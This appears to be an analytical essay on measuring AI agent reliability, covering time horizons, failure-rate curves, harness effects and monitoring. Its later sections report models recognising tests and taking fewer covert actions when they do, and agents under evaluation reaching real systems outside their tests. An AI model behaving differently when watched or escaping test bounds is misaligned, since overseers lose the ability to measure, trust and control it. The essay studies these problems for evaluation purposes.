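Task length is a promising measure of severity, because a user can estimate it before giving the agent the task. But the 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and that success rate is far too low for most uses. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% horizons leaves out reliability entirely. To work out from the 50% horizon which tasks are short enough for an agent to do reliably, one has to know how its success rate changes with task length.

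### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple shape. Suppose a long task consists of many small steps, and failing any of them fails the whole task. If the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, its success rate falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes one-day tasks half the time completes two-day tasks a quarter of the time. Ord fitted this curve to METR's results for six agents and judged the fit about as good as that of METR's own curve, with one constant instead of two.

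If Ord's proposal were right, we could calculate an agent's failure rate at any task length from one number. The proposal also predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

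A constant failure rate fits a later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For tasks of that length, a constant rate predicts failure on about 6%, whereas METR's curve gives 20%.

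The two reported horizons imply a β of about 0.58, which is enough to calculate the rest of METR's curve for this model:

| Success rate | Task length, constant rate | Task length, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.6 hours | 32 hours |
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

The two curves agree at 50% because they have the same half-way point. At 99%, they differ by a factor of nearly 40.

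Other models besides Opus 4.5 also have short 80% horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and reported that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

### How much depends on the fitted curve

The reported 27 minutes is an estimate from a fitted curve. The 50% and 80% horizons both come from that curve, so failures on very short tasks can change the estimate for very long ones. METR (2026) found this effect in Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, where a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve. When METR counted every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, and the 80% horizon almost doubled,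 to over 2 hours.

METR also found a mistake in its method. Until March 2026, its fit included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat, which generally lowered the 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The figures for Opus 4.5 predate the correction. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both of these largest changes applied to Opus 4.5, its horizons would be about 188 and 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is close to the 0.32 expected from a constant rate. METR does not report such a result for this model, but the example shows that the 27-minute estimate alone cannot refute Ord's proposal.

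Hamilton (2026) tested the proposal more directly by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data. This is a standard curve for the lifetimes of machine parts:

p = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The constant s sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1, as with a part that wears out. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

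This persuaded Ord, who in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) gives up the constant rate and concludes that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. However, the Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's in Hamilton's comparison, where each was the better choice for seven models. The two curves are almost identical in the middle but far apart at the ends, and Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and many practical uses need at least 99% reliability.

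### Does the rate really fall within a task?

An agent's failure rate can also appear to fall over time even if its failure rate on each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for their length, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The agent then succeeds at 72% of one-hour tasks overall, with a 50% horizon of 2.6 hours and an 80% horizon of 38 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.24, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 0.32. The overall rate appears to fall because the agent tends to fail at the hard tasks earlier, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy.

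Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and METR's results suggest that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve can always arise from failure rates that are constant within each task if β is at most 1, which holds when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. Opus 4.5 easily meets this condition. The same curve can also arise from failure rates that rise within every task. Success rates at different task lengths therefore can't show how the failure rate changes within a task, however many tasks METR adds.

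Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about how the risk of failure changes during the task. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as to succeed once at an equally difficult two-hour task, because either way it has to work for 120 minutes without failing. This remains true for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. If the risk is highest at the start, the agent is less likely to succeed at both short attempts than at the long one, and if the risk grows during the task, it is more likely to.

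Zhao estimated how many times longer a task would have to be for a model's chance of completing it once to equal its chance of completing the shorter task in both of two attempts. If the failure rate stayed constant during a task, the factor would be 2. For the strongest models, the median was about 1.3 on METR's original tasks and 1.4 on a later, larger set, which suggests that the failure rate rises. On the original tasks, the factor was clearly below 2 for all five of these models, even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. On the later set, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

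This is a new preprint by one author, and its conclusion depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. One is that a long task is like a short one continued. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, so the rate could be rising only because difficulty grows faster than human working time. Zhao's negative result, that nobody has shown that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, is more secure.

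A company whose tasks resemble METR's mixture can use the overall curve without knowing what produces it, but the curve is unreliable for a company with only one kind of task. In the example with two half-lives, an agent given only the hard kind would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, instead of the 72% it would complete on the mixture.

### Human time as a measure of severity

METR measures a task's length by the time people take to complete it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined how well this measure represents difficulty for AI, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and found that it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,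 although both are tenfold increases.

The times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual contractors' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. METR probably overestimates the length of many of the longest tasks, which would inflate the highest horizons. There are also few long tasks. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR now marks any horizon above 16 hours measured with these tasks as unreliable.

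A larger uncertainty is how agents perform on work unlike the test tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to differences that METR itself lists: in the test, a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have consequences. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that agents struggled when they received no clear feedback or had to find information themselves. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

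Some companies now publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow another rough check on the constant rate. Tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first, so if the rate were constant, their success rates would be the squares of the first-row rates, or 5% and 21%. The agents did considerably better than that, as they would if the tasks were a mixture of easy and hard ones.

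Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Task length may explain some of this difference, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 54-point gap, because doubling the length lowered the success rate by only 11 points in October.

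Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR's contractors are new to each task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, horizons from benchmarks would still be three to four times too long. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, a company that judged its agent's reliability from benchmark scores would probably overestimate it.

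### The same model in a different harness

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Changing the harness can affect performance as much as changing the model. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. On the same day, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task.

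The standard harness allows a fair comparison between models from different companies, but a user who wants to know how well an agent will work needs a result for the harness that the agent will run in. METR's time horizons also depend on the choice of harness. Before the main test, METR tries a model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable harness.

In the comparison with metal parts, the unit being tested is therefore the model together with its harness. Users can change the tools, instructions or memory at any time, and each change may produce a unit that nobody has tested. Marcus argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from harnesses and other added software. If he is right, a user with an older harness may see little of the improvement that a new model shows in tests.

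### Tests that a model recognises

A language model, unlike a steel bar under the same load and conditions, may behave differently in a test than in use. The text describing its situation may contain clues that the situation is artificial, such as an implausible company or a conveniently placed password. Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, measured how often models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. During one experimental training run, the share of test cases in which the model expressed this suspicion rose from 2% to 20.6%. These figures count only what the model wrote down, so they may miss cases in which it used clues that it was being tested without mentioning them. The experiments also gave evidence that recognising a test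 makes models take fewer covert actions, such as withholding information from a user.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.4% of cases when it recognises that it is being tested and in 4% otherwise. If it recognises a fifth of the test cases, the measured rate is 3.3%, close to the 4% expected in normal use. If a later version recognises nine tenths of them, the measured rate falls to 0.8%, although the rate expected in normal use is still 4%. Running the same test more often would make the measured rate more precise but would not correct this error.

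This most clearly threatens the last of the five requirements of a failure law, that tests must trigger the same mechanism as real use does. More realistic tests, such as those built from records of real use, should reduce the problem. But testers can't conclude that it is gone just because the model has stopped mentioning tests.

### Monitoring instead of prediction

If tests can't predict how agents will behave, operators could watch them in use and correct problems as they appear. Naam argues for relying on records of real work now that they exist. These records cover the actual tasks, users and harness, so nobody has to measure the severity of a shift or assume that a curve still holds. They can also show changes quickly. OpenAI's figures show how much its agents improved between March and October. They also show which kinds of work the agents still do badly, which a single time horizon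 could not have shown.

Monitoring works well when failures are frequent, do little harm and are easy to notice. If people check an agent's code before using it, the operators can measure the failure rate within days and restrict the agent to the tasks it does well.

The argument against relying on monitoring is that it records failures only after they happen, and even one failure may be too many when an action does serious or permanent damage. In several cases in 2026, agents under evaluation reached real systems outside their tests, and no accuracy curve had measured this kind of failure.

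Rare failures also take a long time to measure in use. A company whose agents complete 1,000 independent tasks a day would need about 30 days without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If the model or harness changed during that month, results from before the change might not reflect the current failure rate. Forecasting rare behaviours from a small number of test queries could shorten the wait, but such forecasts assume that conditions in use resemble those in the test.

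Someone also has to recognise each failure. A program can check whether code runs, but it may not detect that an agent has misunderstood the request or deleted something that nobody will need for a month. Monitoring that misses such failures underestimates the failure rate, most of all for open-ended work, where tests are also weakest.

Operators can make monitoring safer by limiting what an agent can do while they have little experience with it. If the agent can only propose changes, for instance, people have a chance to stop a harmful one. When operators decide whether to remove the limit, they still have to predict how the agent will behave without it, because their records only show how it behaved under the limit.
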